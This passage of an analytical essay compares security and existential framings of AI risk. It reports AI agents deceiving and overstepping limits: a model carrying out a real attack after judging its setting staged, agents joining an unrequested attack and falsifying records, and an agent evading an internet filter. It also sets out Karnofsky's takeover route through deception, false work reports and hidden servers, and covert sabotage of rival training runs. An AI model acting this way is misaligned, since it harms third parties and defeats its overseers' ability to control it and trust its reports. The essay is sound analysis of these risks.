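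Bostrom also thinks a risk can be existential before anyone knows whether it is real. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still calls it an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on their best current estimate. On this view, people still need to estimate a "speculative" risk, and their estimate should be lower because the risk may really be zero.

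### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers can test weak AI systems freely, because a weak system that turns out badly can do only limited harm. But at some level of ability, he argues, a misaligned system could kill everyone, leaving no one to repair the failure. The developers' methods therefore have to work on the first system that reaches that level, which he calls the "first critical try".

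Yudkowsky expects that people could solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts. But he worries that success with weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. A system that can't overthrow its developers has no reason to try, and a deceptive one may behave well until it has a real chance.

Critics reply that AI improves gradually, so developers will meet slightly dangerous systems before very dangerous ones. The dispute resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The LessWrong post *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed might teach people something, but would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. One reader answered that this assumes a lot, and that the real disagreement is whether gradual progress gives people more than one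 try. A comment under another post, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, holds that gradual progress doesn't help with the main difficulty, because however small the steps, there is still a point beyond which "failure kills the observer".

How much gradual progress helps depends on what changes at that point. An engineer who has tested a bridge with 30 tonnes knows a lot about how it will carry 31, because steel behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. This is not always true of AI agents. In Anthropic's case, Mythos 5 went ahead with a real attack after deciding that its surroundings were staged. Yudkowsky fears an AI that behaves worse when it thinks the situation is real, whereas Mythos 5 behaved worse when it thought the situation was fake, but the case still shows that an agent's beliefs about a test can change what it does.

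The critical level also depends on the world around the system. An AI that could seize control of a poorly defended world might fail in a better defended one, and people would then survive to try again. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post by a former colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, questions the step from "everyone would die if someone built superintelligence in today's world" to "everyone will die". That step assumes the world will be much like today's when superintelligence arrives. Less advanced AI may have changed it by then, perhaps by strengthening its defences, though it could also leave more equipment open to attack. Lawfare's reviewer considers the book's central thesis unproven for related reasons, because the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

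### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

Yudkowsky draws on computer security to argue that ordinary controls are not enough. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a security professional explains to a philanthropist why secure software is so hard to build.

Her first example is a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is:

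10^100 / 10^2,400 = 1 / 10^2,300

If the program received a billion random inputs a second, it would not misbehave before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands it may go straight to one of the bad inputs. The professional adds that the attacker need not be hostile. Any process that searches for unusual results can find the rare cases, including an AI agent looking for a way to finish its task. OpenAI's agents were not hostile to the package server, but they kept looking until they found its flaws.

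The phrase "security mindset" is older than the dialogue. A forum post called *Security Mindset* quotes Bruce Schneier's description of people who can't enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. When Schneier learned of a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

Yudkowsky calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". He considers it necessary but easier than the other half of the job, which is protecting a system against its designer's own mistaken assumptions.

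A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will read the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Then he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could keep encrypting keys until he had seven of them in seven places. But an attacker who has found two has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add very little protection. This is a common-cause failure, because one flaw exposes all the keys, and every new hiding place adds code that may contain such a flaw.

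A better design stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The computer produces the hash with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on the password they enter and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file cannot use the hashes to log in. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk, though she may still protect it as a second line of defence.

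Yudkowsky accepts that extra layers can help, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. He objects to relying on several weak barriers in the hope that one will hold. In his example, an amateur encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes in a row, and an intern at the National Security Agency cracks it in an afternoon.

He applies the same reasoning to advanced AI. Even if a system seems unlikely to improve itself overnight while nobody is watching, he argues that its designers should not count on that. The system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked the result. It should also use a new ability only after an operator has approved it, because an operator who has to notice a problem and press a stop button may be too slow.

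Both measures resemble ordinary controls in a power plant. Equipment that stops when it passes a limit is a fail-safe, and a list of permitted actions is a strict form of least privilege. Some ordinary controls also meet Yudkowsky's standard for a primary defence. A one-way link, for example, works without anyone having to guess which commands an intruder will try. An email filter falls short because it depends on recognising the attack.

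His argument counts against the claim that many ordinary controls will be enough because each usually works, but it doesn't reject engineering. It has more force for AI companies than for utilities, because a company can't put an agent behind a one-way link if customers pay for it to act in the world. Nobody has found a design that does for an AI's goals what hashing does for passwords. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the professional says that building a system so new that its makers have to invent their own best practices is serious business. The makers of a superhuman AI would have no equivalent of IEC 62443, the standard a plant manager can look up.

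The limit on self-improvement in Yudkowsky's standard works only if the system measures its progress accurately and can't edit the limit. He acknowledges that such a system might still fail through some other mistake. The second and third lines of defence, which are mostly ordinary engineering controls, would then matter a great deal.

### Many copies acting together

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that a security breach could grow into a permanent loss, but they don't include an explanation of how. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes a route to such a loss that doesn't require an AI more intelligent than people. He sets aside why AI systems would turn against humanity and asks whether they could win if they did.

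Karnofsky starts from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train and to run an AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer. Training takes so much more than running that the computers used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He compares this to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

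That number depends on how much computing power each copy needs. If a copy needs ten times as much as the estimate assumes, the same machines can run only a tenth as many copies. That would still be tens of millions of skilled workers, so the conclusion would hold even with an error that large.

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but doesn't find it very comforting. In his account, the AI copies mostly behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. They might use payment, deception or blackmail to get people to rent property for them. They might also keep using a company's own servers while sending it false reports of useful work. From a few such places they could recruit more people, build weapons and break into other computers, until they were strong enough to overpower everyone else.

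Some of these steps have precedents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack, which nobody had requested, and some falsified their records. An agent in AISI's tests tried to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code, but failed. OpenAI's agents all ran on the company's own models, though, so this is weak evidence that AIs from rival companies would cooperate. They also acted together for days, while the AIs Karnofsky describes would have to keep a secret for much longer.

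The decisive steps have no precedent. No AI is known to have secured property or servers that people could not shut down, and none has come close to matching an army. Stuxnet needed to do neither, so the attack on Natanz is not evidence of whether an AI could.

### Gradual dependence

A society could also lose the ability to do without AI before anything goes wrong. It hands services over to AI one at a time because AI does the work better or more cheaply. The people who used to do the work retire, and nobody trains replacements. Later the AI fails, or pursues ends that nobody intended, and people find they can't safely turn it off.

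In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls it unrealistic to think people could simply turn such systems off. He asks whether anyone could turn off Facebook or X if they proved harmful on balance. People have built them into their daily lives, and powerful interests depend on them. He also doubts that people will refuse to give machines that much power. For example, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Trading programs contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes.

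The early steps on this route have clear precedents. The thinly staffed plant that Hammer describes is a small one. Colonial Pipeline stopped delivering fuel after an attack on its office network, which is a partial precedent for people being unable to do without a system they could physically switch off.

Every society that has lost an automated service has so far restored it or managed without it. For the loss to become permanent, repair would have to take longer than people could survive without the service. Suppose a city stores enough clean water for four days and needs ten days to bring back retired staff and restart its pumps by hand. Lorries can bring water from the next city if only one is affected, but there may be no outside help if every city loses its pumps in the same week and the lorries depend on the same AI as the pumps. Even then, some people would probably survive and rebuild.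 Extinction or a permanent collapse would require something more, such as an AI that kept undoing the repairs.

A failure could also happen slowly, without a sudden breakdown. People might stay alive and comfortable while losing any means of changing how the machines run things. That could be a permanent loss in Ord's sense if the result were bad enough, and no one would know when to start repairs. Because this kind of failure would leave no wreckage, we can learn almost nothing about it from past attacks on infrastructure.

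### Destructive knowledge

Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether AI escapes control. He thinks the more basic danger is the power superintelligent AI would give to whoever uses it. He worries that the laws of nature may allow what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom named this possibility the Vulnerable World hypothesis.

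Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent AI to help create a deadly virus. An AI company can train its own model to refuse. But armies, open-source groups and people who object to restrictions on knowledge will set different limits, and someone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove its training to refuse. According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Making one AI safe therefore doesn't protect the world if somebody else can build or modify another.

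Nielsen adds that alignment research can bring the danger sooner. The technique that made ChatGPT polite came out of such research and helped turn the chatbot into a popular product. That success set off a race that brought more money and talent into AI. He still considers alignment probably necessary but not enough on its own, like arm strength for a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics.

Nielsen's argument is persuasive on alignment but less so on the recipe for ruin. The wish to destroy has a precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and it had chemical and biological weapons programmes. It attacked people with the nerve gas sarin, killed dozens and affected thousands. Scientists have also made dangerous discoveries by accident. Researchers trying to make a contraceptive for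 mice, for example, produced an unusually lethal mousepox virus. But Nielsen says nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin. The knowledge might be useless without materials that are hard to get. He mentions a leading weapons designer who believed a nuclear bomb could be very simple to make, and says the scarcity of nuclear material may be why nobody has built one that way.

He says the best reply is that people will screen orders for synthetic DNA, control laboratory equipment and deal with each new danger as it appears. He expects this to work well at first, but fears that AI will produce dangerous discoveries faster than institutions can respond, and that some attacks may be much easier than any defence. Of the three routes, this is the least like Stuxnet, because the AI could stay under perfect control throughout, and switching it off after a virus had been released would not repair the damage.

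### Shermer's chain of conditions

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that every doomsday story depends on a long series of "ifs", and that the disaster doesn't happen if any of them fails. He quotes the robotics researcher Alan Winfield, who listed five: people would have to build AI equal to humans; the AI would have to understand how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence, and start consuming resources; and people would have to fail to pull the plug.

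Multiplying the chances of the steps is the right way to test such a story, but the result depends on the figures used, and Shermer gives none. If each of Winfield's steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. At 90% a step, it is about 59%. An AI that outwits its engineers at one step is also more likely to outwit them at the next, so the later steps may be more likely than they look in isolation.

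The improbability of a long chain of events also applies to only one scenario at a time. Nielsen's route to disaster doesn't require the AI to improve itself or escape, and Karnofsky's doesn't require superintelligence. If there were three independent routes, each with a 3% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be almost 9%. Shermer's point still applies to any particular scenario, and a detailed one such as Roko's is unlikely to come true as written.

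He also argued that AI had developed more slowly than people predicted, which left plenty of time to build fail-safes. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) answered a similar article by Shermer in *Skeptic*. Torres argued that AI, unlike cars, can help design better versions of itself, so its progress might suddenly speed up, but admitted that nobody knew how likely this was. Slow progress would help only if people used the time to build fail-safes, and Shermer's claim that progress is slow is now hard to defend. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's industrial range in April 2026, but a newer version completed it a month later.

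Finally, Shermer pointed to the "zero percent historical success rate" of apocalyptic predictions. That record is a good reason to distrust people who announce a date, but it is a poor estimate of the risk, because nobody would be around to record a success. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, mocks a similar inference, that machines can't kill millions of people because they never have. Past survival is better evidence about old dangers. Karnofsky reasonably infers from civilisation's survival over thousands of years that natural disasters capable of ending it are rare, but we have no such record of living with advanced AI.

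### Machines that need people

Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still do much of the work of supplying them. An AI that killed those people or wrecked their economy would soon lose its own hardware, as Roko recognised.

AI's dependence on human labour is, for now, one of the best reasons to doubt that an AI seeking to survive would cause human extinction. This reason will weaken as robots take over mines, chip factories and power stations, and the AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would try to reach that stage before attacking anyone. Engineers could track the change by estimating how long a data centre and its suppliers could keep running without human workers.

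The need for maintenance doesn't prevent every permanent loss. An AI that wanted power could keep people alive to do the repairs. The AI in Love's story launches the US nuclear arsenal by mistake and isn't planning for its own future. Nielsen's cultist isn't relying on the computers to keep running afterwards.

Russell says that a superintelligent AI would already have anticipated people trying to turn it off and taken steps to prevent it. He compares pulling the plug to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. But AlphaGo has no access to its own power supply, so anyone in the building can unplug it, however well it plays. Russell's comparison holds for an AI that can influence the people and equipment around its power supply, so whether people could turn an AI off in time depends partly on how much access they have already given it.

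### Warnings from smaller failures

Many people expect smaller AI failures to come first and teach society what to fix. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people may go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, argue that there might be no "warning shot" before superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Book Review*.

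The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against the most pessimistic view. They gave clear warning that agents can escape sandboxes, organise themselves and attack strangers, and OpenAI and Hugging Face fixed many of the flaws within weeks. But a small failure is most useful for preventing a large one when both have the same cause. We can learn little about a patient agent that waits from clumsy ones that attack as soon as they see an advantage. A warning also doesn't guarantee a response, since OpenAI's staff saw the June alarm and let the test continue.

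People can sometimes avoid a disaster without first living through one. Scientists had begun work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some came to believe that immune systems would not recognise the bacteria and that they might spread unchecked. Nielsen reports that many of the scientists working on such organisms published a warning and publicly gave up the research before anyone had made a mirror bacterium. This is the foresight that Bostrom asks for. Stopping was probably easier than it would be for AI, since few companies stood to make a fortune from mirror bacteria.

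### What twenty repaired failures would show

How much people should worry about permanent loss depends on how many serious failures occur and what share of them cannot be repaired. As with repeated break-in attempts, if each failure independently has a chance *f* of being irreparable, the chance of surviving *n* failures is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Take 20 serious failures. If 0.1% of them are irreparable, the chance of surviving all 20 is:

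0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%

If 10% are irreparable, it is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

These figures are invented, and *f* would not stay constant in practice. It would fall as people learned from each failure and rise as AI systems became more capable.

The same calculation shows that a short record is weak evidence about *f*. Suppose people have repaired 20 failures out of 20. We would expect that if *f* were 0.1%, but it would also happen about one time in eight if *f* were 10%, so the perfect record favours the lower figure by only about eight to one. A hundred repairs in a row would almost rule out 10%, but would still happen about 37% of the time if *f* were 1%.

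Even this assumes that future failures will resemble past ones. The infrastructure attacks described earlier all ended in repair, but the attackers were people, or programs that followed people's plans. Many held back, and others made mistakes. The damage was also confined, and enough still worked around it that the Ukrainian companies could send crews to their substations and Iran could install spare centrifuges. These repairs are therefore little evidence that people could recover from a failure that destroyed the means of repair first.

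An AI that adapted, kept attacking during the repairs and reached many countries at once would lack most of these limits. Its *f* might be much higher than that of past attackers, or still very small. We could not find out which from a thousand more repaired attacks of the old kind, because those would only help us estimate *f* for that kind of attacker. Dubber and Lazar's rogue military agent falls in between, since it would be hard to remove but humanity might still be able to recover.

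A record of survival can also hide how close people came to disaster. Ord describes how a US warship dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, while the submarine was out of radio contact. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. In a list of wars and crises, that day counts as a success, just as it would have if there had been a wide margin of safety.

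Reducing either number improves the chance of survival. With 20 failures and an *f* of 10%, preventing 18 of the failures would raise that chance from 12% to 81%. Cutting *f* to 1% instead would raise it to about 82%. Ordinary controls such as least privilege mainly reduce the number of failures. Offline backups, spare parts and trained crews reduce the share that nobody can repair, if they are still available after the attack.

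## What follows for policy under each framing

"Security" has two meanings in AI policy. Engineers who secure a water plant protect its pumps and controllers from anything that could damage them, including the plant's own AI agent. Ministers who talk about national security usually mean protecting the state from its rivals. The security framing is a claim about engineering, and the evidence from Natanz, Ukraine and Poland is relevant only to that claim.

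The two aims often call for the same work. Requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins protects a utility against both criminals and foreign armies. But a government that connects an AI model to a weapons system to stay ahead of a rival may make that system easier to break into. Evidence that firewalls and backups work does not justify connecting the two. The difference is easy to miss when one agency does both kinds of work under the name "security".

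### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 Britain and the United States both renamed their government AI safety institutes. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (still AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

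Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said the new name matched the priorities the team had always had. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI's later self-replication tests and its later report on agents' unsanctioned actions support this last point, since both concern loss of control.

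The American change went further. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that mentions neither safety nor security. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI develops guidelines for securing AI systems and tests models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also examines adversaries' AI for backdoors, resists foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and works towards "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The search for backdoors could help an engineer protect a power grid, but US dominance of standards would not. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports a more relaxed view, that the centre continues the institute's core mission.

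A strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude the risks that the existential framing puts first, because nobody can demonstrate an extinction in advance. The incidents of 2026 have since demonstrated some loss of control, though only of a mild kind.

Critics of the British change wanted different things. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute among the worried experts. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation makes the opposite complaint, that AISI still concentrates on "narrow AI risk". She would have preferred an institute that helped people put AI to good use.

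Heidy Khlaaf accepts the engineering case for security but distrusts the national-security case. In a statement for the AI Now Institute (2025), she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators with no ties to industry. The press release that announced AISI's new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. The AI Now Institute also quotes Khlaaf calling AI companies' national-security language "simply a cover" for gaining power and funding.

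Her fuller argument concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how, in older industries such as nuclear power, society sets a limit for a particular use and engineers then have to show that the system stays within it. For example, a safety system with a safety integrity level of 3 may fail at most once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, and one at level 4, the strictest, may fail at most once in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced this practice with general tests of what a model can do, which set no limit. They blame the combination of talk of an arms race and talk of "existential" risk, because almost any accident looks acceptable if losing to China would be a catastrophe.

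By this measure, the hundredfold reduction in attacks that OpenAI credits to its product safeguards would be at the bottom of safety integrity level 2. This comparison is generous, because a level applies to one safety function in one setting, and nobody had decided beforehand how many break-ins would be tolerable.

Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about people who use the danger as a reason to build faster. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear the same danger and want AI development to stop. "AI could end humanity" leads to "our side must build it first" only if one also assumes that a rival's AI would be worse than one's own.

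Khlaaf and Myers West also answer US Vice President JD Vance, who told a Paris summit that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). In the same speech, given the week of the British renaming, Vance called for "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that engineers make power plants reliable by the methods he was dismissing.

### Stuxnet as a threat to copy

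Love cited Stuxnet to show that people are the danger, and Roko cited it to show what a hostile AI might do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats Stuxnet as a model for governments, arguing that states can deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

A state that builds a superintelligence can dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, but endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stalemate known as mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

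"Superintelligence Strategy" ranks the possible attacks on a rival's AI project from least to most escalatory. Spying is the lowest step, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making processors fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes, and wider hostilities. The paper compares the covert sabotage to Stuxnet and notes that training runs are unpredictable enough for sabotage to pass as ordinary failure. Frequent centrifuge breakdowns helped hide the attack at Natanz in the same way.

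Making sabotage look like an accident helps the saboteur but weakens deterrence. Stuxnet could not deter Iran while Iran mistook the damage for bad luck, and Iran kept enriching uranium after it learned of the attack. A state whose training run fails by chance might also blame a rival and retaliate. As a partial answer, Hendrycks and colleagues want every power to know that the others are ready to sabotage its AI projects, even if particular operations stay secret, and to know what each step on the escalation ladder means.

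In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the proposal seriously but doubts that the standoff exists. He says that each major power would have to believe that superintelligence was near, that a rival believed it too, and that the rival would risk war to prevent it. States have seldom struck first even when the threat was clearer. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage would delay a project by more than a few months, since companies keep backups and AI systems will take over more of the error checking. A state could also hide its project, or avoid large, obvious data centres, though that would be less efficient.

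*Superintelligence Strategy* responds to some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They add that rivals could sabotage it during construction. To separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services, they propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. These responses are stronger on whether sabotage would work than on whether leaders would risk it, where Hendrycks and colleagues mostly assert that no superpower would accept such a large disadvantage.

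Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. But states would need similar verification under MAIM to avoid attacking harmless projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give states time to develop this verification, and Mowshowitz agrees that states should at least have the option ready.

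MAIM also puts national security in conflict with engineering security. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to collect more ways of attacking AI projects and to agree not to fortify their data centres. A state that wants to keep a cyberattack ready has to keep quiet about the software flaws it depends on, and a hospital may be running the same software. The Shadow Brokers leak showed that criminals can get hold of such tools. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to protect their model weights from terrorists. The companies would have to keep out criminals while remaining open to foreign intelligence services, and few security measures can do both.

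### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say warnings about extinction distract from the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf similarly called the story of machines gone rogue at OpenAI a distraction from the real problem.

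Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individual readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

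The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, although the smaller rise could easily be chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they had tested. Whichever headlines people read, they rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

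In the second experiment, however, readers of the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.051), and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

The experiments are good evidence that a reader can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. But a parliament has limited money and time, and what it spends on one risk it can't spend on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

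*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers the charge that talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms. It divides the charge into two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists and whether the talk caused it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the charge predicts.

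They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, developers might remove biased material from training data but do little about existential risk. Their examples show that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received otherwise. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he isn't a neutral judge.

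The British renaming is a clearer case of one concern pushing out another, because a government institute publicly ruled out work on bias. But Kyle's stated reasons for the change were crime and national security. Someone would have to compare staff and budgets across his department before and after the renaming to find out whether the work moved to other programmes, as he said, or shrank.

Amba Kak, a director of the AI Now Institute, has described both possible effects. The institute lists two *Guardian* articles of 15 September 2026 that quote her. In one, she says doomsday warnings have let AI companies present themselves as the only people able to solve problems they created. In the other, she says the news about AI safety has opened a "policy window". The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* used that opportunity to argue from fears of a takeover to a demand for immediate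 regulation.

### Measures that each framing supports

People who disagree about extinction can still agree on a good deal of policy.

| Measure | Security framing | Existential framing | Needs the existential premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access for AI agents | For: limits the damage from any intruder or fault | For: keeps capable systems from gaining power | No |
| Compulsory incident reporting | For: others can fix the same flaw | For: gives early signs of loss of control | No |
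| Hardened infrastructure and offline backups | For | For: makes fewer failures irreparable | No |
| Independent inspection of AI companies | For | For | No |
| Wide access to capable models for defenders | For: defenders can find flaws first | Doubtful: nobody can recall an open-weight model | No |
| A pause until a known fault is fixed | For: an ordinary shutdown | For | No |
| A lasting halt to frontier training | Against: the harm is unproven | For, if rivals stop too | Yes |
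| Threats to sabotage rival AI projects | Against: attackers need unrepaired flaws | Divided | Partly: fear of a dominant rival may be enough |

The case for compulsory reporting became stronger in September 2026. According to The Nation, outside researchers had alleged several break-ins by OpenAI's agents that the company had not confirmed, and OpenAI admitted one, at the software repository RubyGems, after the researchers had reported it. If a company discloses only the break-ins that others have found, the remaining victims won't know that they need to change their passwords.

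Several sources support independent inspection. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) backs the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that would put oversight outside the AI companies, and predicts that a profession of auditors and eventually insurers will develop around it. In their September essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a way to "pace the frontier", a phrase they took from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for slower progress. A company that has to meet a standard before each step will move more slowly, whether or not its inspectors believe in superintelligence.

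### Pauses and promises in late 2026

A power company that finds a fault in its protective relays may stop the plant until it repairs them. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were more like this kind of stoppage than a halt on existential grounds. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training in August, and a hold on the company's largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then promised to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

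OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it did not let anyone outside the company make that judgement. By December AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so either the pause had ended by then or it had not held that model back.

Dagens PS's *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, a Swedish news report from July, says the US Department of Commerce had briefly restricted access to Anthropic's models on security grounds a few weeks earlier.

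On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The security framing favours all three measures, but companies are not legally bound to follow them. A week earlier Khlaaf had argued in *Nature* that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. An auditor that a company may ignore is a weak substitute for such oversight, though the accord could help if a later law made its terms binding.

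### What each framing costs if it is wrong

If the security framing is wrong, people will count on repairing a failure that can't be repaired, and they may have released models that nobody can recall. If the existential framing is wrong, people will lose the benefits of the AI they held back, and defenders will have weaker tools, as Hugging Face did in July.

Policies based on the existential framing can also do permanent harm if that framing is wrong. Patients could die waiting for drugs that those policies delayed, and a missile strike on a rival's data centre could start a nuclear war over a superintelligence that would never have been built.

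Some invented figures show what a decision to pause depends on. Suppose that a year's pause in frontier training costs a million lives through delayed medicines and other lost benefits. With eight billion people alive, the pause saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than:

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percentage points

That threshold is low, and anyone who counts future generations will set it lower still. But it applies to how much the pause reduces the risk, which may be far less than the risk itself. If the chance of extinction were 5% and a rival took the lead, the pause might save nobody, and it could do harm if the rival were less careful.

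Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said before the first atomic test that a chance of more than three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. Compton's limit amounts to 24,000 expected deaths at today's population, and a 10% chance is over 30,000 times that limit.

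A government that confuses the two meanings of security can lose under either framing. Rushing unreliable AI into its own defences to keep up with a rival gives intruders new ways in, even if superintelligence never arrives. If superintelligence is close, the government has also helped speed up the race.

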